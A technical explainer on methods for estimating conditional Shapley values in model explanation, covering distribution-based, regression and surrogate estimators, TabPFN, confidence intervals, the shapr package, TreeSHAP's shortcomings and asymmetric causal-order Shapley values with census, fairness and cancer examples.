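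Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*, sort the remedies into two families. Monte Carlo methods estimate the conditional distribution, draw $K$ sets of values for the missing features, and average the model's outputs:

$$\hat v(S)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K} f\big(x_S,\,x_{\bar S}^{(k)}\big)$$

Regression methods skip the distribution and predict the model's average output from the known features.

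### Drawing the missing features

#### Gaussian distributions and copulas

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining Individual Predictions When Features Are Dependent*, proposed several ways to draw the missing features. The simplest assumes that all the features together follow a multivariate normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The missing features are then also normal once we know $x_S$, with mean and covariance

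$$\mu_{\bar S|S}=\mu_{\bar S}+\Sigma_{\bar SS}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}(x_S-\mu_S),\qquad \Sigma_{\bar S|S}=\Sigma_{\bar S\bar S}-\Sigma_{\bar SS}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\Sigma_{S\bar S}$$

where the subscripts pick out the blocks of $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ that belong to the known and missing features.

For example, suppose income has mean 50 and standard deviation 10, and debt has mean 20 and standard deviation 5, all in thousands. If their correlation is −0.6, their covariance is −30. For an applicant with an income of 70, debt has mean $20+\frac{-30}{100}(70-50)=14$ and variance $25-\frac{(-30)^2}{100}=16$. The conditional rule therefore draws debt from a normal distribution with mean 14 and standard deviation 4, whereas the marginal rule uses mean 20 and standard deviation 5. If the model's output were debt squared, $v(\{\text{income}\})$ would be $14^2+16=212$ under the conditional rule and $20^2+25=425$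 under the marginal one.

This method needs little computation because one mean vector and one covariance matrix determine all $2^n-2$ conditional distributions. But real features are often skewed, have several peaks or take only a few values.

A Gaussian copula handles the skew by converting each value to its percentile in the data, and then to the standard normal value at that percentile. The method applies the Gaussian formulas to these scores and converts the draws back to the original scale. For example, an income at the 97.7th percentile has a score of 2. If the scores of income and debt have a correlation of −0.6, the debt score given this income has mean −1.2 and standard deviation 0.8. A draw of −1.2 lies at the 11.5th percentile, so it becomes the debt that 11.5% of applicants fall below. Each feature can have any distribution, but the method still assumes that the scores are jointly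 normal.

#### Similar rows

The empirical method of Aas and colleagues assumes no particular shape. It measures how far each training row $x^i$ is from the case we are explaining, using only the known features, and turns the distance into a weight:

$$D_S(x,x^i)=\sqrt{\frac{(x_S-x^i_S)^{T}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\,(x_S-x^i_S)}{|S|}},\qquad w_S(x,x^i)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D_S(x,x^i)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

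With one known feature, $D_S$ is the difference between a row's value and the case's value, measured in standard deviations. If the bandwidth $\sigma$ is 0.1, a row 0.1 standard deviations away gets a weight of 0.61, and a row 0.3 away gets 0.011. The method keeps enough of the highest-weighted rows to make up most of the total weight, say 90%. It again splices the case's known values into other rows, but only into these, which already had similar values. It then runs the model on the spliced rows and takes the weighted average of the outputs.

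With a small bandwidth $\sigma$, the average uses few rows and is noisy. Increasing $\sigma$ brings in rows that are not very similar, and the result approaches the marginal rule. Aas and colleagues tried choosing $\sigma$ with a statistical criterion for every coalition and every case, which is slow, and also fixing it at 0.1.

When many features are known, few rows are close to the explained instance on all of them. Aas and colleagues therefore suggest using the empirical method for coalitions of up to three features and the Gaussian or copula method for larger ones.

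#### Trees and autoencoders

The methods so far need numerical features, so categories must be encoded as numbers. Conditional inference trees, which Redelmeier, Jullum and Aas applied to this problem in 2020, handle both numerical and categorical features directly. For each coalition, the algorithm grows a tree that splits the training rows on the known features to separate rows with different values of the missing features. It chooses the feature for each split using significance tests, then chooses the split point using another criterion. To explain a case, we follow it down to a leaf and copy the missing values from randomly chosen training rows in that leaf. Each copy comes from a single row, so the missing values are consistent with each other. The method requires a separate tree for every coalition.

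A variational autoencoder can cover all coalitions with one set of networks. The version that Frye and colleagues built has three parts. An encoder $q(z\mid x)$ turns a complete row into a distribution over a few hidden numbers $z$, and a decoder $p(x\mid z)$ turns $z$ back into a row. A masked encoder $r(z\mid x_S)$ receives only the known features, with −1 in place of the others. Training maximises

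$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x\mid z)\big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,r(z\mid x_S)\big)$$

together with a term that keeps the distribution of $z$ smooth. The first part rewards accurate reconstruction of the row. The second is a measure of the difference between two distributions, and it pushes the masked encoder to give nearly the same $z$ as the full encoder, despite having fewer features to go on. To fill in a case, we pass $x_S$ through the masked encoder, draw a $z$ and decode it. The networks learn about the data and not about $f$, so we can reuse them for any model trained on the same data.

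### Predicting the value function directly

The regression methods rely on the fact that $v(S)$ is the guess with the smallest average squared error. For any guess $c$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(X)-c)^2\mid X_S=x_S\big]=\operatorname{Var}\big(f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\big)+\big(v(S)-c\big)^2$$

Squaring $f(X)-c=(f(X)-v(S))+(v(S)-c)$ gives two squared terms and a cross term. The cross term averages to zero because $v(S)$ is the conditional average of $f(X)$. The first squared term averages to the conditional variance of $f(X)$, which does not depend on $c$. The second is $(v(S)-c)^2$, so the mean squared error is smallest when $c=v(S)$.

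For a single coalition $S$, we can run the model $f$ on all the training rows and fit a second model that predicts $f$'s outputs, not the true labels, from the columns in $S$. This runs $f$ only on real rows, so we don't have to make up values for the missing features. But we need a new regression for each coalition.

A surrogate model handles all coalitions at once. In the general version from Olsen and colleagues, each input has $2n$ entries. The first $n$ hold the known values, with zeros for the missing ones, and the last $n$ mark which features are missing. An applicant with an income of 70, a debt of 14 and an age of 40 becomes $(70, 0, 40, 0, 1, 0)$ when the debt is missing, and the target is still $f(70,14,40)$. Without the marks, a missing debt and a debt of zero would give the same input. Pairing every row with every coalition except the empty and full ones turns a thousand rows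 into 254,000 with 8 features and 65,534,000 with 16.

Frye and colleagues avoid the full table by drawing coalitions at random, with the probabilities from the Shapley formula, and training a neural network $g$ on the squared error. If we average the identity above over rows and coalitions, the network's loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(X)-g(X_S))^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(f(X)\mid X_S)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[(v(S)-g(X_S))^2\big]$$

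Training can reduce only the second term, by bringing $g$ closer to $v(S)$. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the surrogate converges to the conditional value function.

### Why the error cannot reach zero

The average squared error cannot fall below the variance term. For example, if two binary features agree 90% of the time and the model is $f=x_1$, the output is 1 in 90% of the cases where $x_2=1$ and 0 in the rest. The best guess given only $x_2=1$ is 0.9, and its average squared error is $0.9\times0.1^2+0.1\times0.9^2=0.09$. Knowing the conditional distribution exactly would not reduce this error, because $x_2$ does not determine the output.

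Frye and colleagues measured this error on test data for four classifiers:

| Dataset | Marginal rule | Autoencoder | Surrogate | Lowest attainable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 | 0.0436 |
| Abalone | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 | unknown |
| Census income | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 | unknown |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 | unknown |

For the drug data, Frye and colleagues could estimate the floor from matching rows. Subtracting it leaves 0.0005 for the surrogate, 0.0100 for the autoencoder and 0.0198 for the marginal rule. The square roots of these values give typical distances from the true $v(S)$ of about 2, 10 and 14 percentage points of predicted probability. For the marginal rule, this is the distance between two definitions of $v$ rather than an estimation error.

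The surrogate had the lowest error on all four datasets, as expected, since it is trained to minimise this error. It also varied less when Frye and colleagues repeated the training ten times, and it needed roughly a tenth as many runs of the original model for the same precision. The autoencoder is trained to reproduce features accurately whether or not $f$ uses them. But we can reuse it when $f$ changes, whereas the surrogate needs retraining.

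### Which method works best

#### Simulations with known Shapley values

Aas and colleagues simulated data from known distributions so that they could calculate the true conditional Shapley values and measure each method's error directly. In the smaller experiments, they used three features and either a linear model or boosted trees. They drew ten training sets of 2,000 rows and explained 1,000 cases in all.

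With normal features and a linear model, the marginal rule did well when the features were independent, but every other method outperformed it once the correlation passed 0.05. The Gaussian method was generally best on normal data. When the data formed two clusters, the empirical method was best, especially when they were far apart. On skewed, heavy-tailed data with the tree model, the Gaussian and copula methods outperformed the others as the skew grew.

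They also ran an experiment with ten skewed, heavy-tailed features and boosted trees. The average absolute errors in the Shapley values were:

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Marginal rule | 1.182 |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP | 1.181 |
| Copula | 0.526 |
| Gaussian | 0.377 |
| Empirical, $\sigma=0.1$ | 0.307 |
| Empirical up to three known features, then copula | 0.236 |
| Empirical up to three known features, then Gaussian | 0.199 |

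The Gaussian assumption is false here, but using it still removed two thirds of the marginal rule's error. If conditional values are the goal, a crude estimate of the dependence between features can be much better than none.

Aas and colleagues then applied the best combination to a model that predicts mortgage default from 28 features of customers' bank accounts. Its results closely matched those of the marginal rule for features that were almost independent of the rest, but were very different for strongly dependent ones. For one customer, the group of features that lowered the predicted risk most under the marginal rule raised it most under the combined method. Nobody knows the true conditional values for this customer, so we cannot tell how accurate the combined method was.

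#### The comparative study

Olsen and colleagues compared a much larger set of methods on simulated and real data. Methods that assumed a family of distributions were the most accurate, provided the assumption was nearly correct. When the distribution is unknown, as it is for most real datasets, the researchers recommend either a generative method (conditional inference trees or an autoencoder) or a regression similar in form to the model being explained. If $f$ is a random forest, for example, its conditional averages are likely to have steps that another random forest can fit more easily than a smooth curve can.

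The choice also depends on how many cases need explaining. Regression methods are often slow to train but quick to produce explanations, while Monte Carlo methods are often quick to train but slow to produce them. A long training run could make sense for a bank that explains every loan decision, but probably not for someone investigating a handful of cases.

### Tabular foundation models

The comparative study found that separate regressions were usually more accurate than a single surrogate, but training a neural network for every coalition takes too long. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) avoids this training by using TabPFN, a network pre-trained on more than 100 million synthetic tables. TabPFN takes the rows of a new table as context and predicts outcomes for further rows. For each coalition, the user supplies the known columns and the outputs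 of $f$, and TabPFN's predictions estimate the conditional expectations.

In a simulation with eight normal features, methods that assumed normal or nearly normal data performed best. TabPFN was the best of the regression methods, and it beat the generative methods at correlations of 0.5 and 0.9. TabPFN did worse when the model being explained was a random forest.

The true Shapley values are unknown for real data, so the next table gives the squared error between $\hat v(S)$ and the model's output, averaged over coalitions and test cases. Errors are comparable only within a column because the units differ between datasets. Projection pursuit is a regression method that fits a sum of smooth functions, each applied to a weighted sum of the features, and CatBoost is a boosted-tree method.

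| Method | Abalone | Diabetes | Wine | Adult (census income) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Model being explained* | *projection pursuit* | *partial least squares* | *random forest* | *CatBoost* |
| Marginal rule | 8.679 | 0.196 | 0.145 | 0.041 |
| Autoencoder | 1.182 | 0.128 | 0.093 | 0.027 |
| Separate projection pursuit | 1.169 | 0.126 | 0.129 | 0.032 |
| Separate random forests | 1.239 | 0.143 | 0.071 | 0.027 |
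| Separate CatBoost | 1.190 | 0.135 | 0.082 | 0.026 |
| Separate TabPFN (version 2.5, also trained on real data) | 1.136 | 0.125 | 0.129 | 0.029 |

The results fit the advice to choose a regression that resembles the model. Projection pursuit does well on the projection pursuit model, random forests on the random forest, and CatBoost on CatBoost. TabPFN has the lowest error on the two smooth models.

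The paper calls TabPFN "only marginally worse" than the best method where it loses. This is reasonable for Adult, where its error is 0.029 against 0.026, but not for wine, where its error is 0.129 against 0.071 for random forests. Version 2 of TabPFN had an error of 0.144 to 0.145 on wine, about the same as the marginal rule. So for a model built from trees, a tree-based regression still looks safer if there is time to train it.

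TabPFN's main advantage is speed. On a version of the abalone data with one more feature, it took about 4 minutes, while the autoencoder took nearly 12 hours, and its error was 3.3% lower. On Adult, which has 14 features and 16,384 coalitions, the paper reports that TabPFN took three days and the tree-based alternative took 35. TabPFN ran on a GPU and the older methods ran on CPUs, so some of the difference in speed comes from the hardware.

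Using TabPFN as a single surrogate worked less well. Marking the missing features as blank gave errors above 5 on the abalone dataset, probably because the synthetic tables TabPFN was trained on had few entirely blank columns. Adding masked rows to the context helped a lot, but the tested versions accept only about 50,000 rows. This leaves about 197 rows per coalition with 8 features and only three with 14 features.

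### Confidence intervals for global importance

All these methods return a single number with no indication of how far off it might be. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, preprint, September 2026) partly addresses this by constructing confidence intervals for a feature's importance over a whole dataset, though not for its share of an individual prediction.

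The value of a coalition in this game is minus the average squared error of the guess $v(S)$:

$$V(S)=-\mathbb{E}\big[(f(X)-v(S))^2\big]$$

A feature's importance is its Shapley value in this game, which is the average reduction in squared error from learning the feature. Suppose that $f=2x_1+x_3$, all features have variance 1, and the unused feature $x_2$ has a correlation of 0.8 with $x_1$ but is independent of $x_3$. Learning $x_2$ before $x_1$ reduces the squared error by $0.8^2\times 4=2.56$, where 4 is the variance of $2x_1$. Learning it after $x_1$ doesn't reduce the error. Both orders are equally likely, so the importance of $x_2$ is $2.56/2=1.28$.

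To estimate this importance, Gnasso splits the data into folds, fits a Gaussian copula on all but one fold, and uses it to draw missing features for the cases in the remaining fold. If we estimate $v(S)$ from $B$ draws and square the error, random noise in the draws makes the result too large on average. Gnasso instead splits the draws into two halves, calculates an estimate from each, and multiplies the two errors:

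$$\big(f(x)-\hat v^{(a)}(S)\big)\big(f(x)-\hat v^{(b)}(S)\big)$$

The noise in the two halves is independent, so it cancels on average. The importance estimate is the mean of the resulting contributions over all cases, and their spread determines the width of the interval.

In simulations with 500 rows and independent features, the 95% intervals contained the true importance 91–96% of the time. For two features with a correlation of 0.9, coverage fell to 73% and 68%, and Gnasso reports that more data did not fix this. For two features with non-Gaussian dependence, coverage was 80% and 88%.

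The intervals are therefore least reliable when features are strongly dependent, which is when people have the most reason to want conditional values. The intervals can still help detect whether a feature matters at all. In the example above, the interval for $x_2$ excluded zero in all 60 simulations, although it contained the true value of 1.28 in only 70% of them. For correlations of about 0.9 or more, Gnasso recommends reporting one importance for the group of correlated features, or estimating the uncertainty by resampling the data.

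### The shapr package

Most software for Shapley values offers only the marginal rule. The main exception is shapr, called shaprpy in Python, which lets users switch between the Gaussian, copula, empirical, tree, autoencoder, separate regression and surrogate methods with one setting. The regression methods can use any model from a large R collection. When every feature is categorical, the package can also estimate the conditional probabilities by counting. According to the *shapr* paper, the only other library with any support for conditional values is shapiq, which uses a simple tree-based regression.

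With many features, shapr also has to avoid evaluating every coalition. It uses KernelSHAP, a method from Lundberg and Lee that finds the Shapley values as the solution to a weighted regression. The values $\phi_j$ are the numbers that make $\phi_0+\sum_{j\in S}\phi_j$ fit $v(S)$ as closely as possible over all coalitions, with weights

$$k(n,|S|)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

With ten features, a coalition of one or nine features has a weight of 0.1, but a coalition of five has only 0.0014. A random sample that favours coalitions with high weights can therefore give a good approximation. The package can draw each coalition together with its complement and correct the weights for the sampling. In experiments by Olsen and Jullum, this method matched the accuracy of ordinary KernelSHAP using 5–50% of the coalitions.

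The package adds coalitions in rounds and resamples them to estimate a standard deviation for each Shapley value. It stops when the standard deviations are a small fraction of the range of the Shapley values, for instance 1%. These standard deviations measure only the error from skipping coalitions. If the user chose the Gaussian method for data with two clusters, the standard deviations could be tiny even though the Shapley values were far from correct.

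### Why path-dependent TreeSHAP does not give conditional values

TreeSHAP is a fast algorithm for models made of decision trees. Its path-dependent version needs no background data and is meant to approximate the conditional rule. At a split on a known feature, it follows the branch the case belongs to. At a split on a missing feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training rows that went each way.

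These shares reflect only the splits higher up in the tree. For example, suppose the model is $f=x_1x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two binary features that agree 90% of the time, and the tree splits on $x_1$ first and then, if $x_1=1$, on $x_2$. We want to explain the output of 1 at $(1,1)$.

If we know that $x_1=1$, the algorithm takes the correct branch at the top. In that branch, 90% of the training rows have $x_2=1$, so it returns 0.9, which is the true conditional average. If we know only that $x_2=1$, the algorithm reaches the split on $x_1$ first and gives each branch half the weight, because half of all training rows have $x_1=1$. It returns 0.5, although 90% of the rows with $x_2=1$ also have $x_1=1$.

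| Rule | $v(\emptyset)$ | $v(\{1\})$ | $v(\{2\})$ | $v(\{1,2\})$ | Share of $x_1$ | Share of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| Marginal | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| Path-dependent | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.475 | 0.075 |

The two features are symmetric in both the model and the data, but path-dependent TreeSHAP gives $x_1$ over six times as much credit as $x_2$. A tree that computes the same function but splits on $x_2$ first would reverse the shares.

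The same pattern appears in real data. On the drug-use model, Frye and colleagues found that TreeSHAP roughly followed the marginal values but gave more credit to the most predictive feature and somewhat less to the others, which they attribute to trees tending to split on predictive features first. In the simulations of Aas and colleagues, TreeSHAP did slightly better than the marginal rule with normally distributed, mildly dependent features, and worse with ten strongly correlated features.

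### Checking an estimate without the true values

Checking that the Shapley values add up to the right total does not show whether the estimate of $v$ is good. The total depends only on the empty and full coalitions, whose values require no conditional distribution, so it is correct however poor the estimates for the other coalitions are.

The most useful check is the squared error from the two tables of real-data results, which *shapr* calls $\text{MSE}_v$ and the package reports automatically:

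$$\text{MSE}_v=\frac{1}{N_{\text{coal}}}\sum_{S}\frac{1}{N_{\text{test}}}\sum_{i}\big(f(x^i)-\hat v(S,x^i)\big)^2$$

Here $N_{\text{coal}}$ and $N_{\text{test}}$ are the numbers of coalitions and test cases. To compute $\text{MSE}_v$, we need only the model's outputs on rows we did not use to fit the estimator. The variance floor is the same for every method, so if we compare methods on the same rows and coalitions, the one with the lowest $\text{MSE}_v$ should be closest to the true $v$, apart from chance variation in the test data.

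We usually don't know the floor, so a low score doesn't prove that an estimate is good. But the worse of two methods must have an average squared distance from the true $v$ at least as large as the gap between their scores. On the wine data, TabPFN scored 0.129 and random forests 0.071, so this distance is at least about 0.058 for TabPFN. With a few categorical features and plenty of data, we can estimate the floor by counting, as Frye and colleagues did.

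Another limitation is that $\text{MSE}_v$ measures errors in $v$, not in the Shapley values, where those errors can cancel. In the TreeSHAP example, the marginal rule's $v(\{1\})$ and $v(\{2\})$ are both 0.4 below the conditional averages, yet its Shapley values are exactly right. This seems to matter little in practice. *shapr* reports that in simulations by Olsen and colleagues, methods with a low $\text{MSE}_v$ also tended to have small errors in their Shapley values, and the relationship was nearly linear.

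The score can't tell us whether to use the conditional rule in the first place, because it measures only closeness to conditional averages.

A simulation that resembles the real data can provide a further check. Before analysing the mortgage data, Aas and colleagues generated ten artificial features with similar skew and heavy tails, calculated the true Shapley values for a model of those features, and chose the method that came closest. This check measures error in the Shapley values themselves, but its reliability depends on how closely the simulated data resemble the real data.

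## Restricting the order in which features enter

An ordinary Shapley value gives every ordering of the features the same weight, including orderings in which an effect comes before its cause. In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye and colleagues proposed using what we know about causes to choose the weights. Each ordering $\pi$ gets a weight $w(\pi)\ge 0$, and the weights add up to one. The asymmetric Shapley value of feature $i$ is then

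$$\phi_i^{(w)}=\sum_{\pi} w(\pi)\,\big[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\})-v(P_i^{\pi})\big]$$

They use the conditional value function, because they think an explanation has to get the correlations right before it can account for causes.

Their case against equal weights starts with features that carry the same information. Suppose $x_1$ causes and completely determines $x_2$. Each feature can be inferred from the other, so the symmetry axiom requires equal shares. Someone who knows which feature is the cause may prefer to credit only the cause. Putting all the weight on the ordering with $x_1$ first gives it all the credit, since $x_2$ then adds nothing.

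The attributions depend on the assumed causal order, not on which input the model uses. In the earlier example, $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$ and the model is $f=x_1$. Suppose that $x_2$ is the cause. It then enters first and receives the whole 1/2 at $(1,1)$, while $x_1$, the only feature the model uses, receives zero.

### Random-order values

Asymmetric values generally lose only one of the four Shapley properties, symmetry. Frye and colleagues write that they are the only values with the other three, which isn't quite right. With two players, we could give one ordering a weight of 2 and the other a weight of −1. The shares would still add up to the total, be linear in $v$, and give null players nothing. But if the players earn 1 together and nothing alone, their shares would be −1 and 2, which no asymmetric value can produce because its weights are probabilities.

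A fourth axiom, monotonicity, excludes such rules. It requires that no player's share is negative in a game where adding players never lowers the value. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) credits the full result to Robert Weber, who showed in 1988 that these four axioms lead to weighted averages over orderings, which game theorists call random-order values or quasivalues. In 1992, Faigle and Kern studied the case where some players must come before others and every permitted ordering counts equally. Frye and colleagues also use this as their main weighting.

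These axioms allow any non-negative weights that add up to one, so we have to choose the weights as well as $v$.

### Causes first or effects first

The *distal* weighting allows only orderings in which every known cause comes before its effects, and weights them equally. A cause's Shapley value is then the change in the expected output when we learn the cause before its effects. An effect's Shapley value is the further change when we learn it after its causes.

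The *proximate* weighting does the reverse. Effects come first, and a cause gets credit only for what its known effects don't already reveal.

In the earlier example, the severely ill patient on intensive treatment has a predicted risk of death of 0.80, compared with an average of 0.50. The expected risk is 0.82 given only the severe illness and 0.66 given only the treatment. Severity influences treatment, so the distal weighting puts severity first.

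| Weighting | Severe illness | Intensive treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Distal (severity first) | +0.32 | −0.02 |
| Proximate (treatment first) | +0.14 | +0.16 |
| Equal weights | +0.23 | +0.07 |

With severity first, we already know about the illness when treatment enters, so treatment no longer gets credit as a sign of it and has a small negative share. The share is smaller than the 0.1 by which treatment lowers the predicted risk. Since 80% of severely ill patients receive the treatment, learning that this patient received it changes the expected prediction only slightly.

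The distal weighting can use any amount of causal knowledge. If we know nothing about causes, every ordering is allowed and we get the ordinary Shapley value. If we know one feature that influences all the others, we can put it first and let the others follow in any order. If we know the complete causal order, only one ordering is allowed.

### The census experiment

Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They treated four features (age, sex, race and native country) as causal ancestors of the other eight, which include education, marital status and occupation. They assumed no order within either group.

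If the four ancestors must enter before the eight descendants, $4! \times 8! = 967{,}680$ of the $12!$ orderings remain, or one in 495. The permitted coalitions are the 16 subsets of the ancestors and the 255 coalitions that contain all four ancestors and at least one descendant. This is 271 of the 4,096 coalitions, so there are far fewer conditional distributions to estimate.

The calculation also splits into two ordinary Shapley calculations. One divides $v(A)-v(\emptyset)$ among the four ancestors, which form the set $A$. The other divides $v(N)-v(A)$ among the eight descendants, with the ancestors' values known throughout.

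They compared global values, which divide up the model's accuracy. Under the marginal rule, marital status mattered more than relationship (a feature with values such as "husband"). Under the conditional rule with equal weights, these two closely correlated features had equal values, and sex had a fairly small value. When the ancestors entered first, sex had the largest value of the twelve features, about 3% of the accuracy. They consider this significant because 76% of the people are in the same income class, which limits how much accuracy any feature can add.

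The value for sex rises because sex helps predict marital status, relationship, occupation and working hours, which help predict income. With equal weights, many orderings place those features before sex, which leaves less for sex to add. The large value doesn't show that the network uses the sex input heavily, since the conditional rule can give a nonzero value to a feature that the model ignores.

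### A test for unfair discrimination

A variant of the proximate weighting can check for unresolved discrimination, in which a sensitive attribute, such as gender, influences the output other than through channels we permit. For example, women may apply more often to departments that reject most applicants. If we regard the choice of department as a permitted channel, we want to know whether gender still matters once we know the department, so we put department before gender in every ordering.

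Frye and colleagues tested this on two artificial admissions datasets that record each applicant's gender, test score and choice of two departments. In the "fair" data, admission depends only on the score and the department. In the "unfair" data, it also depends on an unrecorded referral, which two thirds of the men and one third of the women have. They trained a separate neural network on each dataset to predict admission.

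When all feature orderings had equal weight, every feature had a non-zero value in both datasets, so the values could not be used to tell the fair process from the unfair one. When department had to enter before gender, the global value of gender was zero in the fair data but not in the unfair data, where gender helps to predict who had a referral.

The appendix appears to contain a mistake. The paper says that 62% of men and 38% of women get in under the fair process, because 80% of women and only 20% of men apply to department 1, the more competitive one. But the printed chance of admission for an applicant with test score $x_2$ and department $x_3$ is

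$$P(\text{admitted})=\operatorname{sigmoid}(x_2+2x_3-1)$$

where the sigmoid function turns any number into a probability and increases with its input. Department 1 adds 2 to the input, so it is easier to get into. Averaging over the test scores, which follow a standard normal distribution, gives an admission rate of about 70% for department 1 and 30% for department 0. About 62% of women and 38% of men would then get in, the reverse of what the text reports.

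Changing the formula to $\operatorname{sigmoid}(x_2-2x_3+1)$ gives the reported figures, so the most likely explanation is a misprint or a switched label. The formula for the unfair data has the same sign problem. The conclusion about the fair data still holds, since neither version of its formula contains gender.

A more important limit is that someone has to decide which channels are fair. A non-zero value also does not prove that the admissions process was unfair. Suppose an unrecorded talent affects both the choice of department and the chance of admission. Men and women who apply to the same department may then differ in talent, and a model can use gender to predict that talent. The value would correctly reflect the model's benefit from knowing gender, even if the admissions staff never looked at gender.

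### Time series

For a time series, the natural order is the order of the measurements. Frye and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network to recognise seizures from one-second recordings of electrical activity in the brain (EEG), each with 178 time steps. The network reached 98.3% accuracy on test data. Only one ordering respects time, so the calculation needs 179 coalitions instead of up to $2^{178}$.

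The asymmetric values fell by a factor of roughly 100 after the first 25 steps. Later measurements therefore add little once we know the early ones. The ordinary Shapley values varied by less than a factor of ten over the whole recording.

The ordinary values used the marginal rule and the asymmetric ones used the conditional rule, so this comparison changes two things at once. The concentration of credit at the start also doesn't mean that the start of a recording is special, because each recording is an arbitrary snapshot of a longer signal and most seizures last at least 30 seconds. If the steps entered in reverse order, the credit would probably concentrate at the end.

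The values do have a precise meaning as gains in accuracy. In a single ordering, the contributions up to step $t$ add up to

$$\sum_{t'\le t}\Phi_{t'}=A(\{1,\dots,t\})-A(\emptyset)$$

where $\Phi_{t'}$ is the global value of step $t'$ and $A(S)$ is the model's accuracy when it knows only the features in $S$. To check this, they trained separate networks on the first $t$ steps, five times for each $t$, and the accuracies closely matched the running totals. The same reasoning works for any division of the features into a group $U$ to keep and a group $V$ to drop. If $U$ comes first, the total for $V$ estimates how much accuracy we would lose by dropping it, without training another model.

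### When an arrow with no effect changes the explanation

Heskes and colleagues found that asymmetric values can change abruptly when we add a causal link that has no effect. Their example is the XOR function, which is 1 if two binary features differ and 0 if they are the same. All four combinations are equally common, so the features are independent and the average output is 1/2.

When the output to be explained is 1, knowing either feature alone still leaves an expected output of 1/2. In either ordering, the first feature therefore adds nothing and the second adds 1/2. Weighting the two orderings equally gives each feature 1/4. Adding an arrow of strength zero from $X_1$ to $X_2$ changes neither the data nor the model, but the only permitted ordering now puts $X_1$ first, so the values become 0 for $X_1$ and 1/2 for $X_2$.

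The jump doesn't go away if the link is weak instead of absent. Let the two features agree with probability $(1+\varepsilon)/2$, where $\varepsilon$ measures the strength of the link, and explain the output of 0 at $(0,0)$. The shares under the conditional rule are:

| Permitted orderings | Share of $X_1$ | Share of $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Both, equally weighted | $-(1-\varepsilon)/4$ | $-(1-\varepsilon)/4$ |
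| $X_1$ first | 0 | $-(1-\varepsilon)/2$ |
| $X_2$ first | $-(1-\varepsilon)/2$ | 0 |

The three rows still differ widely as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero. A dataset could be much too small to show whether a weak link exists, yet drawing an arrow for that link would move all the credit to one feature. Heskes and colleagues also saw this discontinuity when they trained neural networks on samples of 100 points, 100 times for each link strength.

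The example also contradicts Frye and colleagues' claim, in the census study, that placing the ancestors first gives each of them a value at least as large as its conditional value with equal weights. For XOR, the ancestor's value drops from 1/4 to 0. The claim may hold when features mostly duplicate each other's information, as many census features do, but the XOR features are informative only in combination, so the one that enters first adds nothing.

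They advise users to add causal information only after an expert has verified it, since wrong causal relationships would undo the benefits. Expert review helps with arrows that point the wrong way but less with weak links, because an expert may be sure that $X_2$ cannot affect $X_1$ and still not know whether $X_1$ affects $X_2$.

### Hidden common causes

Restricting the orderings also doesn't correct the value function. Heskes and colleagues compare two explanations for a correlation between obesity and sleep apnea. Either a hidden genetic predisposition causes both, or each condition makes the other worse. Neither feature comes before the other in either explanation, so both orderings are allowed and the asymmetric values equal the ordinary conditional ones.

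Suppose a linear model predicts hours of sleep from sleep apnea alone. Obesity still gets credit because it is correlated with apnea, even if the correlation comes entirely from a hidden predisposition to both and changing someone's weight would have no effect on their apnea. To distinguish this case from one where obesity causes apnea, we need a value function based on do-interventions, which Heskes and colleagues also combine with restricted orderings.

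If we know a complete causal order and there are no hidden common causes, this problem disappears. Every permitted coalition then contains the causes of each of its members, so the remaining features have the same distribution whether we observe the coalition's values or set them.

### Genes and disease stage

*How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) argues for asymmetric values in a cancer study. Researchers often judge the importance of genetic data by how much it improves a model that already uses clinical variables such as disease stage. The improvement tends to be disappointingly small. But if genes affect the outcome partly by making the disease more advanced, the disease stage already contains some of their information.

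The study used data on 845 patients with colorectal cancer to predict how long they would survive without a relapse. The features were the activity of 500 genes, two summaries of the genetic data, tumour stage, age, gender and which side the tumour was on. The best model, a type of random forest, had a C-index of 0.754. The C-index is the chance of correctly ranking two patients by risk, and random guessing scores 0.5. Without the genetic data, the C-index fell only to 0.731.

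The researchers then required genes to come before stage, while age, gender and tumour side could come anywhere. With many features, listing all the orderings is slow, so they worked out weights for coalitions instead:

$$w_i(S)=\frac{e(S)\;e\big(N\setminus(S\cup\{i\})\big)}{e(N)}$$

Here $e(T)$ is the number of permitted orderings of the features in $T$. If the only features are genes, stage and age, the permitted orderings are genes–stage–age, genes–age–stage and age–genes–stage. Stage therefore enters after genes alone with weight 1/3 and after both genes and age with weight 2/3.

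These weights depend on the feature, so KernelSHAP doesn't work for this ordering because it needs the same coalition weights for every feature. When there are too many coalitions to list, the researchers sample them differently. For an ordering in layers, like the one in the census experiment, we could still run KernelSHAP on each layer separately.

The asymmetric values divide the 0.254 by which the model beats random guessing:

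| Features | Equal weights | Genes before stage |
|---|---|---|
| Genes | 0.130 | 0.173 |
| Disease stage | 0.091 | 0.062 |
| Age, gender and tumour side | 0.033 | 0.019 |

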